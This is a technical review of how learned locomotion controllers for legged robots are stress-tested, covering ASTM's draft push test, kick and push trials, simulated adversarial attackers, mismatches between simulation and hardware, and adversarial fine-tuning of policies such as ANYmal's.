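In June 2023, the standards organisation ASTM International began work on a test for legged robots (WK86916), with Weng as the technical contact. ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) cites the lack of existing standards in this area as the reason. The test is still a proposal, and ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists no active standards.

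*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes the draft test on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. A 500-gram steel ball, 5 centimetres across, swings from a fixed height and hits the robot's casing. The robot stands with its feet in the same places each time, but its controller holds the body slightly differently from one trial to the next, so the ball does not always hit the same area.

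The Charpy test, which has used a pendulum to break samples of material since 1896, inspired *Dysturbance* (2020), an earlier rig for pushing robots. Gravity makes a pendulum's speed easy to repeat but also limits it. A 500-gram ball that drops 1 metre arrives at 4.4 metres per second with a momentum of 2.2 kg·m/s, a twelfth of what Digit withstood. In the impactor study, Weng and colleagues had themselves objected that pendulums suit mainly small or stationary targets.

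A light hit suits what Chen and Weng measure, which is how far the robot's settled position and heading change from before the impact to after it. A robot that stays up can take many hits, and each one gives a measurement instead of only a fall or no fall. However, when ASTM (2023) announced the project, the aim was to evaluate whether a robot walks without falling over. A robot that barely moves under a light hit while standing may still fall under the same hit while walking.

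### Kicks, hand pushes and automatic shutdowns

Recent fall studies on humanoids often use much less controlled disturbances. Fu and colleagues kicked a physical Tiangong 3.0 robot from several directions and did not measure the force. Some kicks triggered the robot's automatic hardware protection, which ended the trial.

| What happened after the kick | While standing | While walking | While running |
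|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stayed up | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| It fell and got up again | 34 | 1 | 3 |
| Its hardware protection ended the trial | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total kicks | 47 | 10 | 11 |

The group reports that the standing robot got up after all 34 falls in which the policy stayed active, a figure that excludes the eight trials that the hardware protection ended. Counting all eight as failures would lower the success rate from 100 to 81 per cent (34 of 42). The excluded trials are probably not typical, because the protection responds to impacts and may remove the hardest cases. Fu and colleagues list every shutdown, which makes this calculation possible. They also acknowledge that the kicks do not establish the largest force the robot can withstand.

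The table also cannot show that standing is more dangerous than walking. The standing trials tested how the robot gets up, so the testers had a reason to kick harder.

In Azulay and colleagues' G1 trials, the push directions are known but the forces are not. They ran five trials in each setting, so one different outcome would change a success rate by 20 percentage points. They also marked recoveries in which the robot's upper body made unsafe contact. A policy that could not see the terrain sometimes got the robot back on its feet despite such contact, and a count of successful recoveries alone would not have recorded the contact.

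Hand pushes are more informative when the tester measures them. Kim and colleagues measured their pushes on a physical G1 with a load cell, a force sensor. They also disabled stepping, so the robot could resist a push only by shifting its balance. In each of 12 blocks of trials, they recorded the largest sideways push the robot withstood. The median was 69 newtons with their new control method. Without it, the robot withstood no push in any of 12 blocks. Disabling stepping gives a clear outcome but excludes one of the main ways a walking robot avoids falling.

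When testers can't reproduce a simulated force on the robot, they can still compare hardware with simulation by recording the force of a real push, applying it to the simulated robot, and checking whether both fall. But the recorded force depends partly on how the real robot moved under the hand. If the simulated robot gives way sooner, the simulation will keep applying the full recorded force when a real hand might have lost contact.

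## What does a trial on flat ground show about other terrain?

Shi and colleagues attacked the physical ANYmal only on flat ground, for safety, although they expected uneven terrain to be more challenging. A fall on stairs can do far more damage than one on flat ground. A 50-kilogram robot releases about 78 joules for each 16-centimetre step it tumbles down, so a fall down ten steps releases as much energy as a drop from 1.6 metres. The robot may also land on the edge of a step, which concentrates the impact on a small part of it.

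Trials on a level floor are also easier to repeat, because the floor is the same everywhere and the robot can start anywhere. On stairs, a robot that starts a few centimetres further forward may put a foot on the edge of a step instead of the middle, and the same attack may end differently. A tester would have to match the robot's heading and distance from the first step as well as the timing of its stride.

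Flat ground also removes terrain as a cause of the fall. Miki's policy should hardly ever fall there without an attack. On stairs, some robots fall often even without one. In Zhang and colleagues' physical trials, a G1 humanoid trained with domain randomisation crossed the stairs only 47 per cent of the time. If a tester attacked that robot there and it fell once, the fall would be weak evidence that the attack had worked.

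### A fall means more than a survival

A fall on flat ground under a realistic attack exposes a weakness that matters almost everywhere, because most routes include some level floor. The same sequence of disturbances might not topple the robot on stairs, where its feet land at different times and the disturbances could hit at different points in its stride. But there is no reason to expect the weakness to disappear on harder terrain.

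Surviving an attack on flat ground doesn't show that a robot would survive the same attack on other terrain. ANYmal stayed up on a level floor when the attacker added orientation errors of up to 2 degrees. It might still fall with an added error of 1 degree on a wet ramp, where its feet have less grip and its estimator is already less accurate.

### An attacker that uses the stairs

In simulation, Shi's group found that an attacker with terrain heights among its inputs can use nearby stairs. In their example, the attacker first turned the robot towards the edge of the stairs and then used them to make the robot fall. On flat ground, it attacked immediately.

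The pictures of the attack on the stairs span 7.04 seconds, and those of the attack on flat ground span 1.24 seconds. The attacker probably turned the robot through the velocity command, which it controls. At the limit of 0.5 radians per second, the robot can turn about 140 degrees in five seconds.

The long approach is surprising because the attacker loses a point for every time step the robot survives. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses 46 points if the robot falls after 1.24 seconds, 97 if it falls after 7.04 seconds, and 100 if it never falls. If the attacker had learned a quick way to topple the robot from where it stood, using it would normally have scored better. Perhaps no quick attack existed from that position, or training had not found one. Rewards for rocking the robot on the way could also have offset some of the loss from the delay.

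The fall on flat ground came almost six times sooner, so the example doesn't show that a robot is easier to topple near stairs. It does show a kind of failure that cannot happen on a level floor and that a simple stair test could miss if the robot always approaches the steps head-on. Outside the laboratory, an operator or a navigation program could turn a robot towards a stair edge by mistake. Shi and colleagues present the example as a single instance, so it doesn't show how often attackers find this kind of failure.

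### The smallest force that causes a fall

Shi's group also compared failure thresholds on four kinds of simulated terrain: flat ground, rough ground, boxes and stairs. They tested three policies that could sense the terrain. The first was trained without domain randomisation, the second was trained with random pushes, and the third was the second policy fine-tuned against a learned attacker.

The group trained a separate attacker to push the robot under each policy, varying the force limit at random and giving the attacker the current limit as an input. They then lowered the limit on each terrain until the robot stayed up, and recorded the smallest limit that still caused a fall. This is a better method than scaling down a finished attack, as the group did with the orientation errors on the physical ANYmal, because these attackers had also been trained with weak pushes.

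The fine-tuned policy did best, followed by the randomised one. The thresholds varied with the terrain, and Shi and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning made the policy much less vulnerable on difficult, uneven ground. A tester who compared the randomised and fine-tuned policies only on a level floor could therefore underestimate the improvement. The tester could also overestimate a repair that helps on flat ground but does little on stairs.

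Part of the difference between two policies may come from their attackers, since one attacker may have trained more successfully than the other. The ranking is also based on one policy of each kind.

A tester also cannot use the thresholds to predict how the physical ANYmal would behave on stairs, because they measure pushes, while the physical trials used orientation errors and commands. Shi's group did not measure how the smallest harmful orientation error changes with the terrain.

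### Where the humanoid attacker strikes

Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker against a simulated G1 and penalized it for every step on which it acted, so the timing of its attacks roughly indicates when the robot is vulnerable. In their settings, a fall adds 1 point to the attacker's reward and each attacked step subtracts 0.1. The fall bonus alone therefore offsets the penalty for ten attacked steps. Any further attacks must earn enough reward in other ways to offset their penalty, for example by making the robot tilt.

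Zhang's group compared flat ground, slopes, stairs and discrete terrain, where the height of the ground changes abruptly. The attacker disturbed a larger share of steps on the harder terrain, and in one run it did not attack until the robot approached a staircase.

The start of a staircase is a plausible weak point. The robot has to change from a level gait to lifting each foot over an edge, and an error in the measured height or distance of the first step can make it trip. The physical G1 had similar trouble where test surfaces met. Thin ridges at these joins were hard for its terrain map to capture, and the robot often fell there when running the policy trained with domain randomisation. Separate trials on a level floor and in the middle of a staircase would not test the transition onto the stairs.

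However, the share of attacked steps is an imperfect measure of vulnerability, because it depends on how long the robot stays up as well as on how many steps the attacker attacks. Ten attacked steps make up 10 per cent of a run that ends after 100 steps, but only 2 per cent of one that lasts 500. Quick falls on difficult terrain could therefore raise the share even if the number of attacked steps stayed the same.

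The attacker may also be stronger near stairs. If the map gives heights relative to the ground under the robot, the attacker's 20 per cent scaling has no effect on a level floor, so the largest possible error there is the 2.5-centimetre shift. At the top of a 16-centimetre step, scaling adds another 3.2 centimetres, for a total of 5.7. Some of the attacks at the foot of the stairs may therefore reflect the larger possible error rather than a less stable robot.

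### What a level floor leaves untested

Terrain perception is the largest omission. The 208 terrain heights make up 61 per cent of the inputs to Miki's policy. On a level floor, all the points around a foot have about the same height, so a trial there hardly tests how the policy responds to steps and holes. The attacker did not alter these heights either. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suspect that terrain inputs are vulnerable too.

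They also doubt that reinforcement learning is the best way to attack so many inputs at once. On the physical robot, their attacker controlled six numbers per step, and adding the terrain heights would raise that to 214. Zhang's group later used reinforcement learning to train an attacker with 423 outputs, including two for each of 121 terrain heights, and it toppled the humanoid. This suggests that the number of inputs is not itself an obstacle, although the altered heights may have contributed little to the falls.

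A level floor also leaves the robot's grip mostly untested. If a robot of mass m stands on a slope of angle α with friction coefficient μ, the friction left over to resist a downhill push is

$$F_{\text{spare}} = mg\,(\mu\cos\alpha-\sin\alpha)$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ at 0.5, the lowest value in Rudin's training range, a 50-kilogram robot has 245 newtons to spare on level ground. On a 22-degree slope, the angle that Zhang and colleagues used in their physical tests, it has only 44. A steady push of 100 newtons would make it slide on the slope but not on the level. A walking robot needs some of this friction for its own movements, so its real margin is smaller in both cases.

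Slipping in turn makes the state estimator less accurate. On wet or uneven ground, the estimator's own errors might exceed the attack's 3-degree limit, and an attack would add to them. In a later test, Shi's group treated errors of up to 5 degrees as realistic. Surviving a 3-degree attack on a dry floor may therefore be no harder for a robot than walking normally on a slippery one.

### A safer order for physical trials

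Simulation can narrow down which physical trials to run. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe physical testing as risky and inefficient. They train a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2 in one simulator and test it in another, where a policy that depends on the peculiarities of the first is likely to score badly.

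The tests score flat ground, waves, slopes, stairs and obstacles separately, and treat going up and going down as different tasks. Every terrain except flat ground has ten levels of difficulty. A binary search, which halves the remaining range after each result, finds the hardest level at which the policy succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. The search tries at most four of the ten levels.

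Wu and colleagues use scripted commands and random variations in the physics, with no learned attacker, and their policy has no terrain sensors. A tester could run attacks through the same kind of terrain-by-terrain screening. The following order for the physical trials is an inference from the evidence above and not an established procedure:

1. Run the attack on each terrain in two simulators. Note the smallest limit that causes a fall on each, and set aside attacks that work in only one simulator.
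2. Test the robot on a dry, level floor, first without an attack and then with limits that start low and rise. Use motion capture to record the estimator's own errors.
3. Stay on the level floor and feed the policy false terrain heights, such as a step that does not exist. This tests terrain perception without the danger of a fall down real stairs.
4. Make the level floor slippery. Measure the estimator's errors again before adding any attack.
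5. Move to one low step or a gentle ramp, with padding and an overhead support. Count the falls without an attack, then attack during the approach as well as on the obstacle itself.
6. Leave full staircases and steep or wet slopes until last. Near an edge, let software override any command that would steer the robot over it.

Tests on each new surface should start again from a low limit, because the robot may tolerate less there than it did on the level floor. The false step in the third stage tests only how the robot reacts to an obstacle that isn't there. Testing how it reacts to a real step missing from the map requires a real step.

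Adding one difficulty at a time makes the cause of a fall easier to identify, but a robot that copes with a wet floor and a dry step might still fall on a wet step. The last trials should therefore include the combinations that caused falls at the smallest limits in simulation.

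## Where do simulated and physical weaknesses differ?

When a tester applies the same disturbance to a simulated robot and a physical one, there are four possible results.

| | Physical robot fails | Physical robot stays up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot fails | Shared failure (a) | Simulation-only failure (b) |
| Simulated robot stays up | Hardware-only failure (c) | Safe in both (d) |

The letters stand for the number of disturbances with each result. The ANYmal attack gave a shared failure at 3 degrees and a safe result in both settings at 2 degrees. A hardware-only failure is the more dangerous mismatch, because the robot falls after passing its simulated tests. A simulation-only failure mostly wastes effort, but it can also lead engineers to train a policy against a failure that never happens on hardware.

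Two ratios describe how well a simulator does:

$$\text{confirmed}=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \text{covered}=\frac{a}{a+c}$$

For the wheeled LeoRover, 95 per cent of simulated failures also occurred on the robot, and 67 per cent of the robot's failures also occurred in simulation.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tests for a robot arm, also found more failures on hardware than in simulation. In 57 of its paired trials, the arm succeeded in simulation but failed in reality, and only 10 trials had the reverse result. One cause of the real failures was a plastic bin that weighed far less than its simulated version, so the arm knocked it out of place.

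Training probably contributes to this imbalance. Engineers train a policy in the simulator until it rarely fails there, but training cannot remove weaknesses that the simulator doesn't reproduce, and it can even add new ones. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), which examines a neural network that predicts how an ANYmal moves, describes policy training as adversarial to the simulator because the optimiser searches for whatever behaviour earns reward in the simulator. The policies that failed had strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than a policy that walked.

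A learned attacker has the opposite bias. It earns the same reward for a fall caused by a simulator error as for a realistic one, so it may produce more simulation-only failures than ordinary tests do. Outcomes near the limit of balance also vary between trials, so running only one trial in each setting can put a disturbance in the wrong cell of the table.

### Motors that cannot follow the policy

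Some simulated movements are beyond the real motors. A quick step that saves the simulated robot from falling will not work on hardware if the real motor cannot deliver the torque. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for the four-legged Unitree Go2 with and without limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, body tilt and sudden changes in the policy's output. The policy trained without limits exceeded the most often violated limit on 53 per cent of time steps, compared with 0.5 per cent for the policy trained with them.

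A policy that scores higher in simulation can transfer less well to hardware. One policy with a bounding gait reached an average terrain level of 3.72 in simulation, against 3.11 for a policy that also minimised energy use, but the energy-saving policy transferred more robustly to the physical Go2.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a policy may also look smooth in simulation only because heavy damping in the simulator's joint model absorbs its jerky commands. They trained two dance policies for a humanoid, one with a penalty on abrupt responses and one without. Both worked on the real robot, but the motors audibly oscillated at high frequency under the policy trained without the penalty.

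### A spring that training left out

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, tested how policies cope with joint physics that their training never included. Their robot, TOCABI, is a humanoid that stands 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. Its motors drive the joints through 100:1 gears. The torque that reaches the joint is hard to predict because the gears' friction changes with speed and their response depends partly on their recent motion. Simulators often leave these effects out.

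The group shows that changing a simulator's masses, friction or damping has the same effect as adding an extra torque at the joints:

$$\tau_{\text{total}}=\tau_{\text{requested}}+\Delta\tau(s,p)$$

Here τ_requested is the controller's torque command, and Δτ is the extra torque, which depends on the robot's state s and the randomised parameters p. Applying τ_total in the unmodified simulator produces the same motion as changing the parameters. Domain randomisation can produce only the extra torques that the simulator's formulas allow. If none of the randomised parameters produces a spring-like torque, widening their ranges doesn't prepare the policy for one.

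Cha and colleagues instead generate the extra torque with a small neural network that has random weights. The network takes the robot's state as input and outputs up to 50 newton-metres of torque at each joint, plus forces of up to 80 newtons on the body. The simulator draws new weights for every episode and never trains the network. The disturbances therefore react to the robot's movements, as an attacker's do, but are not optimised to make it fall.

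They compared this method with domain randomisation and with random force injection, which adds noise and constant offsets to the torques. All the policies trained in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of robots at once on a graphics card. The group then tested them in another simulator, MuJoCo, at a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. In the hardest joint test, a spring with a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian pulled each joint back towards its starting angle. The policies reached these average speeds, in metres per second:

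| Training method | Normal joints | Maximum damping and friction | Added springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random force injection | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| State-dependent torques | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

With the springs, two of the three policies trained with domain randomisation collapsed, and the third made no progress. The policies performed fairly well, however, under a modest change of a familiar kind. When the group widened the randomised ranges by 10 per cent and varied the ground friction further in a separate test at 0.4 metres per second, the success rate with domain randomisation fell only from 94.1 to 89.5 per cent.

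The new method did best, but the robot still lost more than half its speed. At 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from the starting angle, each spring exerted 50 newton-metres, the largest extra torque used in training. Beyond that angle, the springs exerted more torque than the policy had been trained on.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much the springs harmed the policies trained with domain randomisation, because those policies reached only about half the commanded speed even with normal joints. The springs also pull the joint towards a fixed angle, whereas a flexible gear sits between the motor and the leg and lets the leg lag behind. The test therefore shows that unmodelled physics can make a policy fail, but not how much the flexibility of TOCABI's real gears matters. None of the hardware trials added springs.

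Dao and Fern found the same limit in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, using a simulated Go2 with a spring at one rear joint. They tried to imitate the spring by adjusting the joint's friction and inertia, but policies fine-tuned in the adjusted simulator did much worse than the original policy. A small network that added torque based on the joint's recent movement imitated the spring well enough for fine-tuning to help.

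### Ground that gives way

Cha's group also tested the simulated TOCABI on soft, rough ground with altered feet, none of which had been part of training. All three policies trained with domain randomisation fell within six seconds. Two of the three trained with random force injection fell during the one-minute run, and all three trained with state-dependent torques stayed up.

On the physical robot, all three training methods worked on an uneven and slippery laboratory floor and followed commands about equally well. The group then had TOCABI walk at 0.4 metres per second on a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. Every policy trained with domain randomisation fell. Some trained with random force injection crossed the mat, while others fell or veered badly off course. All the policies trained with state-dependent torques crossed it. The methods ranked in the same order as in simulation, although the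 mat was only 2 metres long, which takes five seconds to cross at that speed.

The robot's fall on the soft mat is a hardware-only failure if the tester compares it with the firm simulated ground used in training. Once the engineers soften the simulated ground, the robot falls in simulation too, so the failure is shared. Whether a weakness appears "only on hardware" depends on the simulator and its settings, so a report that makes this claim should name the simulator.

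If the simulator's friction value is wrong, a weakness can appear only in simulation or only on the real robot. Suppose a 50-kilogram robot needs 200 newtons of grip to withstand a push. A level floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 can supply 245 newtons, but one with a coefficient of 0.3 can supply only 147. Only the physical robot slips if the simulator uses 0.5 and the real floor's coefficient is 0.3, and only the simulated robot slips if the values are reversed.

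Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to perform a Japanese festival dance. The robot danced for 9.7 minutes on a hard floor without a safety rope, but Shehata lists soft flooring among the problems still to solve.

### Time that passes while the policy computes

Many simulators pause the physics until the policy has produced its output. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the action then appears to take effect immediately, however long the computation takes. A real robot keeps moving during sensing, computation and communication, so each command is based on an outdated state.

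The size of the effect depends on the robot. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, measured a delay of more than 50 milliseconds on the Mini Pupper 2, an inexpensive four-legged robot. A body rolling at 1 radian per second turns 2.9 degrees in 50 milliseconds, which is about the largest orientation error the attacker was allowed to introduce on ANYmal. ANYmal's fitted motor delay of 7.5 milliseconds would account for only 0.4 degrees at the same speed.

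Engineers can prepare a policy for delay if they know about it. Weddington and colleagues modeled the average delay in the simulator and used a network that takes time into account. The resulting gait tolerated an extra 320 milliseconds of delay. For a humanoid, *Booster Gym* (2025) describes measuring the delay between sensor and motor and varying it from 0 to 20 milliseconds in training.

Delay can also produce simulation-only failures, because a disturbance timed to the simulated stride may reach the real robot at a harmless moment.

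### Position estimates that drift

*Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2026) compared a standard estimator with the true motion and confirmed that state estimates get worse as a foot slips more. A slippery floor therefore adds two differences from simulation, less grip and worse state estimates.

Shehata's dancing robot shows how errors in estimated position can cause falls only on hardware. The noise usually added in training averages out to zero, so the policy learns to rely on the estimate. On the physical robot, the estimate drifts, and the policy makes the robot step sideways to correct a displacement that never happened. This led to falls in a 43-second routine with long periods on one leg.

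Shehata retrained the policy with errors that persist instead of averaging out. The new policy learned to rely less on the position estimate and gave the first sustained performance without a safety rope. Its final reward in simulation was lower than the previous version's (35.4 against 40.3), so choosing between them by simulated reward would have meant picking the worse policy for the real robot.

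The attack on ANYmal may have transferred to hardware partly because Shi and colleagues gave the simulated robot orientation errors, which the physical robot already had. An attack space built from known differences between simulation and hardware seems more likely to reveal shared failures than one chosen for convenience.

Another of Shehata's hardware failures came from a file rather than from physics. The file carries the trained policy to the robot, along with settings such as the stiffness and damping of each joint. Random variation from training leaked into these settings. The policy was excellent in simulation, but the real robot trembled, veered and fell, and no software reported an error.

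### Digit's backward falls

Dao and Fern tried to remove such mismatches by correcting the simulator with data from the robot. They record 64 walks of four seconds each, just over four minutes in total, and then adjust the simulator until its joint angles, joint speeds and policy outputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones. For a single joint, they sort the n values from simulation and the n values from hardware and compare them in order:

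$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\right|$$

Here x_(i) and y_(i) are the i-th smallest values in each set. Sorting discards the values' order in time, so the two robots don't have to start in the same state or stay synchronized. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the policy in the corrected simulator.

The method worked on a physical Go2 with a spring tied to one rear leg. The original policy failed when commanded to walk to one side at 1 metre per second, and in other directions it drifted by up to about 2 metres. After fine-tuning, the robot could walk in all tested directions and drifted by about half a metre at most. The recordings contained no successful fast sideways walks, but the slower ones provided enough information for fine-tuning.

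The method failed on the humanoid Digit. Digit's policy walked backward in simulation, but the physical robot became unstable and fell every time it received a backward command, so the recordings contained no successful backward walking. Dao and Fern could not find simulator settings that reproduced the fall, and the policies they fine-tuned in the adapted simulator failed in the same way as the original.

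Adding recordings of the falls would not solve the problem. Dao and Fern point out that falls are chaotic, so two that begin almost alike can develop very differently. The policy's outputs are also erratic in states from which it cannot recover, because training episodes end when the robot falls and the policy gets almost no practice in those states. Two recordings of the same kind of fall may therefore have little in common for the simulator to match.

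If the recordings consist mostly of falls, the optimiser can match them with any change that makes the simulated robot fall over, such as unrealistically weak motors. The policy would then train against a fault that the real robot doesn't have.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* found that simulators trained on recordings without falls almost never predict one. The most useful data probably come from just before a fall, while the robot can still recover. For Digit, that might mean recording very slow backward steps under an overhead support, much as slow sideways walks were enough for the Go2.

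### Missing failures and predicted failures

Two studies from 2024, neither of which used a legged robot, seem to disagree about how far simulation can be trusted. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) looked for failures that their simulators had missed in a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block to a target and a small race car that followed a curved path.

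The researchers first ran simulations across a grid of conditions, such as the block's starting position or the car's speed. They then made only 20 hardware runs with the arm and 30 with the car, under conditions judged safe from the simulations. For roughly the last ten runs on each robot, they chose the conditions one at a time. After each run, they updated a statistical model of the risk and picked the next condition from those the model still predicted to be safe.

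The group then tested its predictions in 20 new physical runs per robot. The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages.

| Robot | Data behind the predictions | Failures predicted correctly | Safe runs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Simulation only | 1 of 9 (11%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Arm | Simulation and hardware | 8 of 9 (89%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Race car | Simulation only | 4 of 11 (36%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
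| Race car | Simulation and hardware | 11 of 11 (100%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |

The study's headline accuracies of 11 and 36 per cent cover only the runs that failed. Over all 20 runs on each system, simulation alone predicted the outcome correctly 55 per cent of the time for the arm and 65 per cent for the car. But 15 of its 16 mistakes were the dangerous kind, where the system failed only on hardware, and the other was a false alarm.

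The arm's simulator modelled the block and the tip that pushed it but not the arm itself, so it allowed movements beyond the arm's reach. The car's simulator left out sideways tyre slip, so it greatly overestimated the speed at which the real car would begin to fail.

In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) started from failures that the simulator did contain. Their method alternates between sampling conditions that are both plausible and likely to cause a failure, and adjusting the policy to cope with them. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale car that used a depth camera to drive among other vehicles. A crash predicted in simulation also happened on the real car, and the repaired policy avoided a crash in the worst case the method could then find for it.

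They also measured how often each policy failed under randomly drawn conditions:

| Policy | Failure rate in 1,000 simulated trials | Failure rate in 20 physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

In the physical tests, the original policy failed five times and the repaired policy failed once. If the two policies were equally safe, the repaired one would do at least this much better by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

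The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. Parashar's group found that the simulator covered few of the robot's failures. Dawson's group found that the simulated failures they tried on the robot also occurred there. For example, a simulator without tyre slip can correctly predict a crash at one speed and miss a crash at another. Parashar and Chuchu Fan worked on both studies.

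RADIUM's figures suggest that its simulator missed something too. If the original policy failed 4.4 per cent of the time on hardware, only about one in 700 sets of 20 trials would include five or more failures. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot predict failures that the simulator doesn't model, such as those caused by loose cables or lost data packets.

Parashar's method would be hard to apply directly to a learned attack on a walking robot. Each of its test conditions had only two numbers, so 20 or 30 runs could cover the range reasonably well. The attacker on the physical ANYmal chose 300 numbers every second. A tester could still use the method on a few summary quantities, such as floor friction and the attacker's limit, and run some of the hardware trials in conditions where simulation predicts that the robot will stay up.

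### Checking in a second simulator

Repeating an attack in a second simulator takes very little effort and puts no robot at risk. Simulators calculate contact and joint forces differently, so a fall that depends on how one simulator calculates them may not occur in another. Testing in a second simulator can also catch faulty policies before they reach the robot. Zhao and colleagues found that policies that consistently pushed joints past their limits in the first simulator failed to transfer even to MuJoCo, another simulator.

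The same policy can perform very differently in different simulators. In *PolySim* (2025), a humanoid policy trained only in Genesis had a success rate of 12 per cent in MuJoCo. A fall in the second simulator may also be a false alarm. *SKooP* (2026), a study of legged locomotion, notes that Isaac Gym sets motor rotor inertia to zero by default, which causes failure in MuJoCo. With a small positive inertia, which every real rotor has, none of the reported runs failed. When two simulators give different results, a tester should therefore look for the cause before discarding the attack.

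The second simulator is a better filter if engineers have compared it with the robot. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), the researchers used a MuJoCo model they had validated against hardware. *Booster Gym* also supports testing in MuJoCo, with joint movements recorded during ten seconds of walking at 0.5 metres per second. But agreement during steady walking is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate when the robot slips or lands on a bent leg, as attacks make it do.

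Even a good second simulator can't rule out errors that it shares with the first. Both may load the same robot description with the wrong mass, give the policy a perfect orientation estimate, ignore computing time or assume a firm floor. Shehata replayed his policies in MuJoCo through the same software that runs on the robot, yet he describes the corrupted joint settings as a fault that appears only on hardware.

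Filtering can remove simulation-only failures from the list of attacks, but it cannot add hardware-only failures that the first simulator never produced. To look for those, a tester has to train a new attacker in the second simulator and deliberately give that simulator softer ground, longer delays or drifting estimates. Cha's group softened the ground in MuJoCo without using an attacker, and the policies that fell there also fell on the gym mat.

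## Does repairing a weakness found in simulation help the physical robot?

In the few published trials, policies trained against a learned attacker have done better on the physical robot than the policies they were meant to improve on. The reason is less clear, because the repaired policies may also have trained for longer or under harder conditions, and either could help without an attacker.

### Attack, fine-tune, attack again

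To repair a policy with the method of Shi and colleagues, engineers load the trained policy and its critic, a second network that estimates how much more reward the robot will receive, and resume the original training. Most of the simulated robots still receive random pushes and noise, but the rest now face the attacker. The policy's reward and the rest of the training setup stay the same.

A policy trained this way may learn to withstand little beyond the attacks that one attacker tends to use. The engineers therefore hold the repaired policy fixed and train a new attacker against it. If the new attacker makes the robot fall, they repair the policy and test it again. Otherwise, either the repair has worked or the search missed a remaining weakness.

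Later studies run the cycle in different ways. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* describes 1,000 updates of ordinary training followed by five rounds, each with 200 updates for the attacker and 200 for the policy. In their humanoid study, Zhang and colleagues switch between training the attacker and the policy every 100 updates. Their attacker keeps what it learned in earlier rounds, which saves time but may keep it close to its old strategy.

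### One side, then the other

To show what repeated rounds can do, Shi and colleagues left a known gap in the simple didactic policy's training. They applied random pushes only within 45 degrees of the robot's forward-backward line, so the policy never had to withstand a push from the side.

The first attacker made the simulated robot fall by pushing it to one side. After fine-tuning, the policy withstood stronger pushes to that side but was still weak on the other. A second attacker exploited the remaining weakness, and after another round of fine-tuning the policy resisted pushes to both sides better than at the start.

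The first attacker could earn its reward with one reliable way of causing a fall, so its training did not push it to find a second. A single repair therefore targets only the weakness that the attacker exploited. But the group also tested each version of the policy with constant pushes, recording the smallest force that toppled the robot in each direction. The repairs helped against these pushes too, so the policy had learned more than how to handle one attacker's timing.

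Engineers may be able to repair a mirrored weakness like this in one round. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for asymmetric behaviour to the policy's training, and the closed-chain study has a similar one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}}=\left\|\pi(s)-M_a\,\pi(M_s\,s)\right\|^2$$

Here M_s swaps left and right in the robot's state s, and M_a does the same for the joint targets that the policy π produces. The penalty is zero if the robot's response to a push from the left mirrors its response to the same push from the right. Repairing a weakness on one side should then also repair it on the other, although neither study tested this by repairing only one side. The penalty doesn't help with weaknesses that have no mirror image, such as a tendency to fall backwards.

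### The repaired ANYmal

Shi's group also repaired Miki's perceptive policy, which had been controlling the physical robot when it lost its balance. During fine-tuning in simulation, each robot had a 5 per cent chance of facing the attacker instead of random disturbances. The attacker could combine orientation errors, commands and foot forces. A new attacker trained against the repaired policy failed to make the simulated robot fall.

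The group then raised the limit on orientation errors to 5 degrees, which they considered realistic. If roll and pitch are both wrong by that much, the "down" direction that the policy receives is off by about 7 degrees. Re-trained attackers failed both in simulation and on the physical ANYmal, even though an operator also disturbed the robot during the physical test. The original policy had failed at orientation errors of 3 degrees.

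This is the only repair covered here that was tested by attacking the physical walking robot both before and after. But the attackers in the second test had already failed in simulation, so there was little reason to expect them to work on hardware. Also running the original attack, which had destabilised the robot at 3 degrees, against the repaired policy would have made the test more demanding. The paper also doesn't give the number of physical trials.

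The group also tested the repaired policy on difficult surfaces without an attacker. On a slippery wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original policy but reacted and stayed up with the repaired one. In training, the attacker had never softened the ground and had imitated slipping only by applying small forces to the feet, so the repair seems to help with more than the exact disturbances used in training. Again, the group shows examples but gives no success rates.

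The repaired policy also coped with rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and steep mountain roads. These outdoor trials are weaker evidence that the repair helped, because the original policy had already completed a mountain loop without a fall.

To check whether the repair had made the robot walk worse, the group compared average joint torque and the error in following velocity commands before and after fine-tuning.

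| Terrain | Change in average joint torque (N·m) | Change in average tracking error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.42 | +0.002 |
| Rough | −1.76 | −0.006 |
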